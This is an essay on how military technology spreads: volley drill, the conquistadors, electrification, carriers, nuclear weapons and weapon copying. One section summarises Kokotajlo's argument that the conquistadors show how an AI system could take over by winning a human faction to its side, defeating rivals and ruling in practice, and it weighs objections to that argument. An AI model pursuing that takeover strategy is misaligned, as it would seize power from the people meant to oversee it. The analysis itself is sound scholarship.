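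Roberts was right that the Dutch did something new with muskets. Between shots, a musketeer had to pour in powder, ram down a ball, prime the pan and reset a smouldering cord, and he could do little against a charge. In December 1594 Maurice's cousin William Louis sent him a diagram of a solution, which they called the countermarch. The front rank fired, then walked to the back and reloaded while each rank behind it stepped forward and fired in turn. By the time the last rank had fired, the first was back at the front with loaded guns.

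If each man needs T seconds to fire, walk back, reload and return, a formation of n ranks fires a volley every T/n seconds. The table below shows 600 musketeers, using an invented round figure of 120 seconds for T.

| Formation | Men across the front | Time between volleys | Shots per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ranks, only the front rank fires | 60 | 120 seconds | 30 |
| Ten ranks, countermarch | 60 | 12 seconds | 300 |
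| Five ranks, countermarch | 120 | 24 seconds | 300 |
| One rank, everyone fires together | 600 | 120 seconds | 300 |

The countermarch lets the 540 men behind the front rank use their guns, which they could not otherwise do safely. It does not speed up loading. A single line of 600 would fire as many shots per minute, but it would be hundreds of metres long and have no loaded guns for most of the two minutes after each volley. That would leave it exposed to cavalry, which can cover a hundred metres at a canter in about twenty seconds.

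Enemies exploited the time gunners needed to reload. At Raichur in southern India in 1520, the sultan of Bijapur had at least 400 heavy guns but lost a battle to the cavalry of Vijayanagara. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) quotes the historian Richard Eaton, who blames the defeat largely on gunners who could not reload before the horsemen reached them.

Drill also allowed thinner formations. If training cut the cycle from 120 seconds to 60, the same men could stand in five ranks instead of ten and still fire a volley every 12 seconds, with twice as many muskets in each. Maurice's infantry usually stood ten deep and Gustavus's six. The system depended on every man taking about the same time, because a man who was slow or turned the wrong way held up the ranks behind him, who were all carrying powder and lit cord. John of Nassau, another member of the family, therefore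 divided the handling of each weapon into numbered movements and had an artist draw them. The manual that Jacob de Gheyn published in Amsterdam in 1607 showed 42 positions for the musket. In 1599 the Dutch had also paid to equip their whole field army with weapons of standard sizes.

The manual soon appeared in French, German, English and Danish, and printers pirated it. Rivals could therefore get much of the Dutch advantage in organisation from a book, but they still needed officers and months of pay to put the drill into practice. Parker thinks the countermarch had limited practical value until muskets became more accurate and quicker to load. The figures in the table do not account for misfires, panic or soldiers losing their place in the smoke.

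### Volley drill in East Asia

East Asian armies also had slow weapons and found much the same solution, in some cases earlier. In 1388 the Ming general Mu Ying, facing war elephants in south-western China, arranged men with guns and fire arrows in three lines that shot in turn. In a manual published in 1560, another Ming general, Qi Jiguang, told musketeers to fire in layers, one at each signal, and forbade them to all fire at once.

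Many historians doubt the most famous Japanese example of volley fire, in which Oda Nobunaga's 3,000 gunners are said to have fired in three rotating ranks to win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. The rotation comes from later accounts. There is better evidence that Japanese troops used volleys by the 1590s, when they invaded Korea. The Koreans responded by training musketeers with the help of Qi's manual and Japanese defectors. In the 1650s Korean gunners helped Qing forces defeat Russians in the Amur region.

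These cases do not refute Roberts's account of Europe. Maurice's cousin took the idea from Roman writers, and it could have changed European armies even though Chinese generals had thought of it first. But the cases are a serious problem for anyone who uses drill to explain Europe's lead over Asia. China had a large tax-collecting bureaucracy and standing armies centuries before it had muskets, so drill can't have produced them there. And once several countries had volley fire, it could give Europeans an advantage only if they did it better or had better guns. The Ottomans changed their volley fire during their 1593–1606 war with the Habsburgs, and may even have improved on European methods, according to Subrahmanyam and Parker.

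### Three small expeditions

Spain and Portugal made their most famous conquests decades before Maurice began drilling his troops. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay about AI, compares three of these conquests. The table combines its figures with other common estimates. The numbers for the defenders are very uncertain because they come largely from the winners.

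| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | about 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final siege | perhaps 40,000 or more near the first battle | perhaps 20,000 at Malacca |
| Weapons and ships | steel, 13 horses at first; 16 cannon and 13 boats at the siege | steel, 67 horses, a few guns | steel armour, ocean-going ships with heavy guns |
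| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Inca factions and subject peoples | smaller local forces |
| Disease | smallpox from 1520 | an epidemic before he arrived | no important part |
| Political division | many cities resented Aztec rule | a civil war had just ended | rival rulers and ports |

Cortés defeated the Aztecs with an army in which Spaniards made up about one man in a hundred. He had first taken the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace, then beaten a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the capital, drove him out with heavy losses. He recovered in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and returned with the army that took the city. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, so Cortés had boats built and armed with cannon, and used them to cut off its food while his allies fought along the causeways.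 The siege needed both the allies and the boats, because the Spaniards could not have surrounded the city alone and the allies had no comparable boats.

Pizarro had fewer men and took a bigger risk. He invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his largely unarmed attendants and captured him. Atahualpa's main army was camped nearby but did not attack, so the first fight tested the Spaniards only against a surprised escort. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner, then killed him and found new allies among the Inca factions.

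In both places the defenders lacked horses and steel, and they had no time during either war to start breeding horses or making steel. Access clearly mattered. But the invaders also differed from the defenders in tactics, experience of conquest and resistance to disease, so we can't tell from these two cases how much each difference contributed.

Albuquerque's campaigns are more useful for that, because his opponents had cannon and steel too. Subrahmanyam and Parker describe a battle in 1502, before those campaigns, in which 18 Portuguese ships defeated about 90 Indian ones. The Portuguese sailed past in a line and fired heavy guns at the waterline, while the Indian ships carried only small guns that did no structural damage. Yet the advantage in guns was not always decisive. At Chaul in 1508, an Egyptian and Indian fleet beat a Portuguese squadron that was short of gunpowder. The Portuguese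 won off Diu the next year, after the Egyptians' local allies abandoned them.

Albuquerque captured Goa for good in 1510, after taking it and losing it once. By 1513 he was telling his king that the city made better iron guns than Germany. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to seize the key ports by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. Muslim merchants from Kerala continued to trade there in defiance of the Portuguese. Where Albuquerque succeeded, he took ports that his ships could supply and defend, and he left the large land empires alone.

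### Sharman against Parker and Hoffman

The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks the military revolution explains little of Europe's early overseas expansion. His article *Myths of military revolution* (2018) argues that the features that defined the revolution in Europe were missing from European expeditions overseas. He thinks Europeans expanded before industrialisation by winning local allies and especially by deferring to powerful non-Western states. The Portuguese at Macau, for example, paid rent to Chinese officials. He extends the argument in a later book, *Empires of the Weak*. The New York Journal of Books review reports that he attributes the American conquests to alliances and disease rather than better weapons. StrategyPage's review, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, highlights his comparison of Europeans with the Ottomans, Mughals,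 Safavids and Chinese, who were building vast land empires in the same centuries.

Subrahmanyam and Parker concede much of this. They say that the Spaniards did not particularly need the military revolution in Mexico and Peru, and that 168 men could never have destroyed the Mughal empire. They defend the narrower claim that armed sailing ships were critical to European success in Asia and that artillery fortresses helped Europeans hold what they had taken. The Portuguese fortress at Malacca, for instance, survived a siege in 1568 by a force about ten times the size of its garrison. Subrahmanyam and Parker think Europeans could expand against India and later China only after about 1650, when competition among the European powers had produced further improvements.

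Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the military revolution. Sharman is right that infantry drill and large permanent armies had almost nothing to do with the early conquests. But Philip Hoffman, whose tournament model explains why European rulers kept improving their weapons, includes warships and fortresses in gunpowder technology, and by that definition technology helped the Portuguese a lot. Hoffman also thinks technology helped attract allies. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they joined him, so they had seen what his men could do. If that influenced their choice, it is a mistake to treat allies and weapons as competing explanations.

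Sharman's argument is strongest for Asia before about 1750, where Europeans held coastal bases and Asian rulers mostly let them trade. It explains Bengal less well, which the East India Company conquered from 1757 onwards, before factories had changed weapons much. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indians, which fits his emphasis on local support. But European officers had drilled them in European methods, and the Company paid them largely from taxes it collected in India.

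### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote his essay in reply to the common argument that an AI system could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined, which would require almost godlike powers. He offers the three expeditions as counterexamples. The invaders controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and often fought one another. Their technology was better than their enemies', but in his judgement not overwhelmingly so.

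Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even with their better local knowledge. So he credits the conquistadors with a second advantage besides equipment, skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. By analogy, an AI system with somewhat better software and judgement might win over a human faction, help it defeat the others and end up as the real ruler.

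He developed the idea in a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes conquest as a way of persuading people to obey. A conqueror beats one rival, gains followers and uses them against the next. This describes Mexico more accurately than the image of a few hundred men defeating millions, since the two sides at the final siege were roughly similar in size. Cortés didn't need superior force when he landed, but he needed something close to it by the end and got it by recruiting, which limits what the case can prove.

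Matthew Barnett replied that disease, rather than technology or cunning, was the main reason the American empires fell. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late 1800s, when quinine helped protect them from malaria. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by nine tenths, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. Barnett thought a society that had lost that many people would barely function, so its remaining numbers meant little.

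The timing of the epidemics gives each of them some support. Cortés had already captured the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala when smallpox arrived, but he took the city only afterwards. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and helped set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's conquests, but Barnett thought that capturing trading ports was too ordinary a success to be much evidence about AI. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay that such conquests may require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

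Another reply disputed Kokotajlo's claim that the technological gap was modest. It quoted a military historian who said Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology and thought a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages over them as the Spaniards did. If that is right, Mexico and Peru show what a small force can do with a very large technological lead. Kokotajlo said in his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that they came close to annihilation several times. The point about armour is fair, but the Spaniards had no reason to give up their horses or steel swords.

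Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only successes. He predicted a third case like Cortés and Pizarro before he had heard of Albuquerque, which counts slightly in his favour. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Three successes by neighbouring kingdoms within about 25 years, one of them partly modelled on another, are enough to show that a conqueror need not start with most of the power, but not to estimate how likely a takeover by an AI system would be.

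The conquest of Peru partly tests the idea that experience made the difference. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and rebelled in 1536, after more than two years of watching them closely. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco, where the garrison had horses and many Andean allies.

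## Electricity in the British and Russian militaries

Muskets and cannon each had one main use, and a ruler who lacked them could hire a gunmaker or copy a captured gun. By 1914 electricity had dozens of military uses, from searchlights and telephones to the machines that made shells. To benefit fully, an army needed thousands of electricians, firms to supply parts, and factories with cheap power, and it could hardly create all of these by itself. In *Engines of power*, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe therefore look for the source of military advantage in the civilian economy.

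They treat electricity as a general-purpose technology, which means it keeps improving, has many uses across many industries, and needs changes in other technologies before it reaches its full benefit. Screws don't qualify because, although almost every industry uses them, their only use is to fasten things together.

### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe claim that such technologies have broad military effects, that these effects take decades to arrive, and that some of the largest come indirectly, through higher industrial productivity.

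Electricity had so many uses that its military effects were hard to foresee. In the 1880s and 1890s, writers expected electric rays and shocks that would win wars outright. Armies and navies instead got many smaller improvements. Searchlights protected harbours at night, electric circuits let one officer fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together, and radio let fleets coordinate over long distances. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who spent much of his career electrifying the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", according to the 2021 draft of *Engines of power*.

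Electricity also helped militaries indirectly, through factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Electric motors provided just under 5 per cent of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. In wartime the same factories could make weapons in huge numbers. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by its end. Electricity was not the only reason, since the government was also spending vastly more on aircraft. A study of five industrial countries questions whether electrification raised productivity much, though later research contradicts it.

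To show the delay, Ding and Dafoe date several military uses of electricity.

| Use | First in service | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–1905 | 1914 (Britain, with gaps) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–1918 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
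| Electrically driven army machine guns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s |

The dates are weaker evidence than they appear for Ding and Dafoe's claim that submarines, which were not a general-purpose technology, spread with a much shorter delay than electricity. The first modern submarine entered the American navy in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets 13 years later. British naval radio took 14 years from first service to wide use. Radio looks much slower only if the count starts with Heinrich Hertz's laboratory demonstration of radio waves in 1888, and counting submarines from their early experiments would lengthen their delay too. The claim is stronger for electricity as a whole, because important uses kept appearing for decades. Radar became a significant military technology only in the 1940s.

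### The industrial dependency hypothesis

From these claims, Ding and Dafoe derive their industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology gives the greatest advantage to militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology. Civilians have far more uses for such a technology than soldiers do, so most of the money, talent and technical standards come from the civilian economy, and the armed forces have to follow.

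Before the First World War, the American army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had also equipped its coastal forts with direct current while civilian industry was changing to alternating current. Maintaining a separate system became so expensive that the army adopted the civilian standard.

The hypothesis differs from the simpler idea that rich countries fight better, because two equally rich countries could have very different electrical industries. It also differs from Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which covers one innovation at a time, whereas a weak electrical industry would hold back radio, searchlights and fire control for guns at once.

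### Britain and Russia

Russia was a pioneer in some parts of electrical warfare. Its electrically fired mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of 1853–1856, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian navy's mine school. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russia jammed the radio transmissions of Japanese battleships. The Russian military also paid for research and foreign travel, trained scientists and subsidised domestic electrical firms.

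Russia still lacked a large electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe calculate that its electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not make the equipment, even with government support.

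At Tannenberg in August 1914, the Germans destroyed a Russian army and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies in the campaign had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt messages properly, so the Germans read their marching orders. Britain, by contrast, had an effective military radio system and used civilian electrical engineers to intercept German signals.

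Historians also blame the Russian defeat at Tannenberg on bad supply and poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. The failure to encrypt messages was itself partly organisational, because encryption depends more on codebooks and trained clerks than on an electrical industry.

Russia was also much poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been less open to new technology. To rule out these explanations, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. If poverty or conservatism had caused Russia's failure with electricity, Russia should have done about as badly with submarines.

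Russia did better with submarines than with electrification. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and Ding and Dafoe rate its best classes as equal to the best foreign boats. In 1912 it launched the first submarine designed to lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916–1917. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25. Ding and Dafoe argue that Russia did better here because a submarine fleet needs only a small group of skilled engineers, which a determined navy can train, whereas electrification needs skilled people nearly everywhere.

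### How much two countries can prove

The submarine comparison is a clever way to draw more evidence from two countries, but it has weaknesses. No common scale exists for comparing a gap in submarines with a gap in electrification. Sinkings also depend on how many targets passed by, and Britain's submarine fleet in 1914 was several times the size of Russia's. The control case isn't fully separate from electricity either, because submarines ran on electric motors and batteries when submerged. Russia also depended on Germany for engines, which it could no longer get once the war began.

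A more serious problem is that Britain was not the leader in electrical manufacturing before 1914. It was far ahead of Russia but behind Germany and the United States, and foreign companies owned some of its largest electrical factories. If industrial strength mattered most, Germany should have beaten Britain at electronic warfare. Instead, the British read German naval and diplomatic codes, with much help from captured codebooks and good organisation.

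The United States had one of the world's best civilian electrical industries, which made military electrification possible but did not ensure that the navy would adopt it quickly. The navy could have begun using radio in 1899, yet it took about 15 years to integrate the technology fully. Senior officers disliked a device that let people on land give orders to a captain at sea.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Their evidence shows that a military can try hard, pioneer several applications and still fail to electrify, but it can't show how much of the gap between Britain and Russia came from the electrical industry. The hypothesis also overlaps with the explanations based on access and organisation, because a civilian industry supplies both components and people who know how to use them. Russia's missing transformers were a problem of access. Its shortage of electricians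 was harder to classify and much slower to fix, because foreign suppliers could not supply a whole profession of electricians.

### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, whoever invented it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says technologies matter only once they reach their potential users, which for a general-purpose technology include nearly every sector. Many scholars instead think a country rises by dominating the newest industries, an idea known as leading-sector theory.

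In his account, a broad supply of ordinary engineers makes this possible. A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but adapting it to mines, mills and offices takes thousands of competent people.

Ding's evidence from the second industrial revolution, in the late 1800s, concerns Germany, Britain and the United States. Germany had the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry, so under leading-sector theory it should have had the advantage. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools, which let many American industries make standardised parts, and notes that Americans also applied basic chemical processes more widely. Electricity supplied only 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, so it plays a smaller part in that early rise than one might expect.

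Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. American policymakers had feared that it would do so by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). But computers spread more widely in the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Even in 2000–2005, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan, by Ding and Dafoe's calculation.

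The Japanese case seriously weakens leading-sector theory, but it gives less direct support to Ding's theory. Japan had about half the population of the United States, so it would have needed roughly twice the output per person to become the larger economy. It also suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s, and the slow growth that followed may have discouraged firms from buying computers. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding says he is not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise, only an account of how technology contributed if it was the driving force.

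Other scholars object that the theory is easier to apply in hindsight. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist Daniel Drezner points out that governments can't use the theory unless they can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He also thinks Ding neglects politics, because the spread of a technology creates losers who may resist it. Wei and Solingen, also reviewers, want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread technology well, since otherwise one might call a country's institutions good just because the technology spread there.

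### Horowitz on AI that spreads quickly

Drezner argued in 2019 that general-purpose technologies reduce the gaps between countries, because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. Horowitz makes a more conditional argument in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. If militaries can use much the same AI as shops and banks, companies around the world will have a commercial reason to copy any advance, so being first would bring only a short advantage. He compares this to railways, which moved armies quickly but soon spread to many countries because they were commercially useful. Competitors would end up with systems of similar quality, and might try to win by having more of them or using them better.

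Horowitz also describes a world in which the most important military AI has no civilian equivalent. A program that coordinates an entire battle, for instance, may need secret data and protection against enemy deception. Rivals would find such a program harder to copy, so the leader could stay ahead for longer. Expensive computing could have the same effect if only the richest countries and companies can afford it.

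In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards the view that AI will spread quickly. He expects most military uses to resemble commercial ones, and he thinks a few companies or countries are unlikely to monopolise knowledge of AI. He makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, a system that could work across many fields and write other algorithms, which he thinks would give its first owner a substantial advantage.

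Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, expect military AI to matter most in areas such as logistics, intelligence and communications, and to favour countries with many ordinary AI engineers over those with a few star researchers. If the strongest militaries also have the best links to such engineers, AI could reinforce their lead. By analogy with electricity, they think military AI's main effects might not come until around the 2050s.

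### What faster spread would change

The two sides often mean different things by "spread". Horowitz is mainly concerned with how soon a rival country can get a capability, while Ding and Dafoe focus mainly on how long each country takes to put a technology to use throughout its armed forces. The invented figures below show why the difference matters. In this example, use rises steadily from nothing to 100 per cent in both countries, and the rival starts later.

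| Years each country takes to reach full use | Rival's late start | Largest gap in use | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 years | 25 percentage points | 50 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 100 percentage points | 15 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 20 percentage points | 6 years |

If AI spreads within countries much faster than electricity did but rivals still start ten years late, the leader's advantage is far larger but doesn't last as long. Five years in which one side has fully adopted AI and the other hasn't begun could be long enough to decide a war. Horowitz's prediction that leads will be small holds only if rivals start soon after the leader, as in the last row.

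Ding and Dafoe's assumption of a long delay is the one most at risk. They submitted their final revision on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Electricity needed new wires and rebuilt factories, whereas people could use a chatbot on computers they already owned. Ding and Dafoe could fairly reply that trying a chatbot does not reorganise an army, just as buying one dynamo did not electrify one. Training, security checks and new procedures may still take years.

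Rapid spread of AI would not by itself refute the industrial dependency hypothesis, because countries with more engineers might also adopt AI sooner. The hypothesis would be weaker if AI could do the engineers' work, adapting itself to each new task. Wei and Solingen ask a related question, whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its own replication drives its spread. A broad supply of engineers would then matter less, and access to the strongest models and the chips to run them would matter more.

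Horowitz's argument also relies on the vulnerable assumption that rivals can copy what they see. A state that only rents access to an AI model never gets a copy to take apart, as it could with a dynamo it had bought. Even if AI replaced skilled workers, a country cut off from its suppliers could still lack equipment it needs. Unlimited free electricians would have helped Russia a great deal in 1914, but they would still have needed German transformers.

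## Copying aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and stealth fighters

Single weapon systems are easier to study than electricity, which had so many military uses that it is hard to say when a country had finished adopting it. With a weapon system, historians can usually tell which states tried to get it, when they tried and whether they succeeded. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, bases his adoption-capacity theory on such cases. He concludes that expensive innovations favour rich states, but that these states often struggle when an innovation requires them to reorganise. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli think that he and most other scholars underestimate how hard it has become to copy the hardware itself.

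### Adoption-capacity theory

The theory is about major changes in how leading armed forces fight. It starts from what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when the first user shows others what the innovation can do. The bombing of Hiroshima was the demonstration point for nuclear weapons. Other states can then try to adopt the innovation or counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

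Their choice depends partly on financial intensity, which is how much money a state must raise to adopt the innovation. Financial intensity depends mostly on the cost of each unit, and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. The choice also depends on organisational capital, Horowitz's term for an organisation's ability to change its recruiting, training and operations. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, he rates a military higher on this measure if it defines its job broadly, spends more of its budget on experiments, and is young. He counts its age from the country's last change of regime or last defeat in a major war, because he assumes that organisations grow rigid until such an upheaval.

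| | Modest reorganisation | Deep reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads fast and widely, and the first user's lead is short | Spreads slowly, and new or small actors may overtake established ones (suicide bombing) |
| **High cost** | Spreads to a few rich states and widens their lead over the rest (nuclear weapons) | Spreads to very few, and whoever masters it first leads for a long time (aircraft carriers) |

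Horowitz puts the battleship in the middle on both counts.

An innovation that requires deep reorganisation can give a state a long lead because rivals can't buy the reorganisation. But the previously strongest state may not be the first to master it. Rich states often have large bureaucracies committed to older methods, which can let a more flexible rival get ahead.

The theory's weak point is its measurements. Horowitz uses the organisational capital of an innovation's first user to estimate how much the innovation requires, but that user may have had far more than it needed. The reviewer also complains that he defines organisational capital loosely enough to invite circular reasoning.

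### Aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy was slow to see what carriers could do, but it had about as many as its rivals. Leaving out small escort carriers, Britain had eight in December 1941, Japan had nine and the United States had seven. Japan could launch more carrier aircraft together, and it attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers. A year earlier, the British had sent 21 biplanes from a single carrier against the Italian fleet at Taranto and put three battleships out of action. British officers clearly understood by then that carriers could cripple a battle fleet, but the Royal Navy could not launch attacks on anything like the Japanese scale.

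Organisation explains Britain's lag in carrier aviation better than lack of money does, since Britain was richer than Japan. For most of the period between the wars, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft and gave them a low priority, while the American and Japanese navies ran their own air arms. But Britain expected to fight within reach of enemy air bases in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, so its newest carriers had armoured hangars, which left room for fewer aircraft. Some of the gap reflects a sensible decision to design ships for where they would fight, which adoption-capacity theory doesn't try to explain.

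Most navies never adopted carriers. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, another review of the book, quotes Horowitz's observation that far more countries chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Several navies that bought carriers never learned to fight with them as the Americans did, and Horowitz treats the ship and the way of fighting as separate, spreading at different rates.

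That distinction is useful, but it makes success hard to define. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz sets the bar so high that even France's *Charles de Gaulle*, a nuclear-powered carrier with catapults, seems to fall short. Many countries also have no reason to send aircraft far from home, so their lack of carriers is weak evidence that they could not have adopted them.

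### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons at first required much less reorganisation. The United States dropped its first bombs from modified versions of a bomber it already flew, and even a badly run army can do enormous damage with a crude weapon. The hard part is making the explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States spent about $2 billion on the bomb during the Second World War, and more than four fifths of that went on plants to produce these materials.

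Few states have nuclear weapons, as the theory predicts. Ten have built them, and nine still have them. Horowitz adds that the cost falls as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience. A government can also pay for a nuclear programme gradually, because a bomb, unlike a battleship, is still worth having if it arrives decades late.

Money can't be the whole explanation, since Germany and Japan could afford nuclear weapons but haven't built them, while North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has. Horowitz argues that many rich states have gone without them because they rely on an alliance with the United States. His book also uses a survival model to estimate the chance that a state without the bomb will get it in a given year, but with only ten adopters, there is very little data for the estimate.

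Suppliers have also tried to keep the technology from spreading. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing to restrict their sales. Pakistan got round these controls. The engineer A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998.

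Khan's network later sold centrifuge parts and a bomb design to Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 without enriching a significant amount of uranium. Pakistan and Libya had access to much the same designs, but Pakistan had far more engineers who could use them. Supplier controls probably slowed both countries, but they hindered Libya much more because it could not make the missing parts itself.

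### A statistical test on suicide bombing

Horowitz's main statistical test concerns suicide bombing, which he treats as a military innovation because it changes how a group fights. It costs little money, but a group has to recruit differently and accept the loss of trained members. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) notes that three of the most successful groups of the previous era, the PLO, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it in the short or medium term. Of the three, only Fatah, the PLO's main faction, ever did, almost two decades after the tactic appeared.

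In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing, to see whether this pattern was general. Groups founded more recently were more likely to adopt it, and he took this as evidence that older organisations are less flexible.

Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, dispute how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and broke up a year later counts as 23 years old, though it never had time to grow rigid. More seriously, 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted it because it was well known by then and suited the wars they were fighting, rather than because they were young and flexible.

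The Gillis also wanted to separate groups that could not adopt the tactic from groups that had no use for it. They assumed that groups facing heavily mechanised armies had more reason to adopt it, so they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred enemy soldiers to the analysis. In seven of their nine models, the effect Horowitz had found was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of a group's incentives.

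That is a fair objection to their measure, but it doesn't fix the problems with his. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there isn't one, and the Gillis say they still think organisation affects the spread of military innovations in general. After the test, the remaining evidence for the theory is mostly a few historical cases.

### Why a stolen design may not be enough

Horowitz focuses mainly on what a military does with a weapon once it has one. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that building the weapon has become the bigger obstacle. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any component may interfere with another. The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n components, is about 125,000 for 500 components and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, and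 engineers divide an aircraft into sections partly to limit interactions, but the number of things that could go wrong still grows much faster than the number of parts.

Software has grown too. According to the Gillis, the F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 5.6 million. Small physical errors also matter more than they used to. Three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

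To copy such a weapon, a state first needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and skilled people needed to use foreign knowledge. Before 1914 a country could get much of this from its civilian factories, because the machine tools that made bicycles, sewing machines and cars could also make weapons. Civilian factories are less help with a stealth coating, which has little use outside the arms industry.

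The copier also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully write down. An engineer may know that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why. This knowledge is spread across very large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a small part of it.

The Gillis' best example is Fogbank, a secret material used in American nuclear warheads. When the US government needed more of it in the 1990s and 2000s, it repeatedly failed to make any, because there were few records and most of the people who knew the process had left. The Gillis report that producing it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

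The Gillis also use absorptive capacity to explain a Soviet failure. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to copy them. Soon afterwards, in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, with controls from a Norwegian firm, in violation of Western export rules. In this case, a state could buy much of the missing capacity from sellers willing to break the rules.

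### The Dreadnought and the F-22

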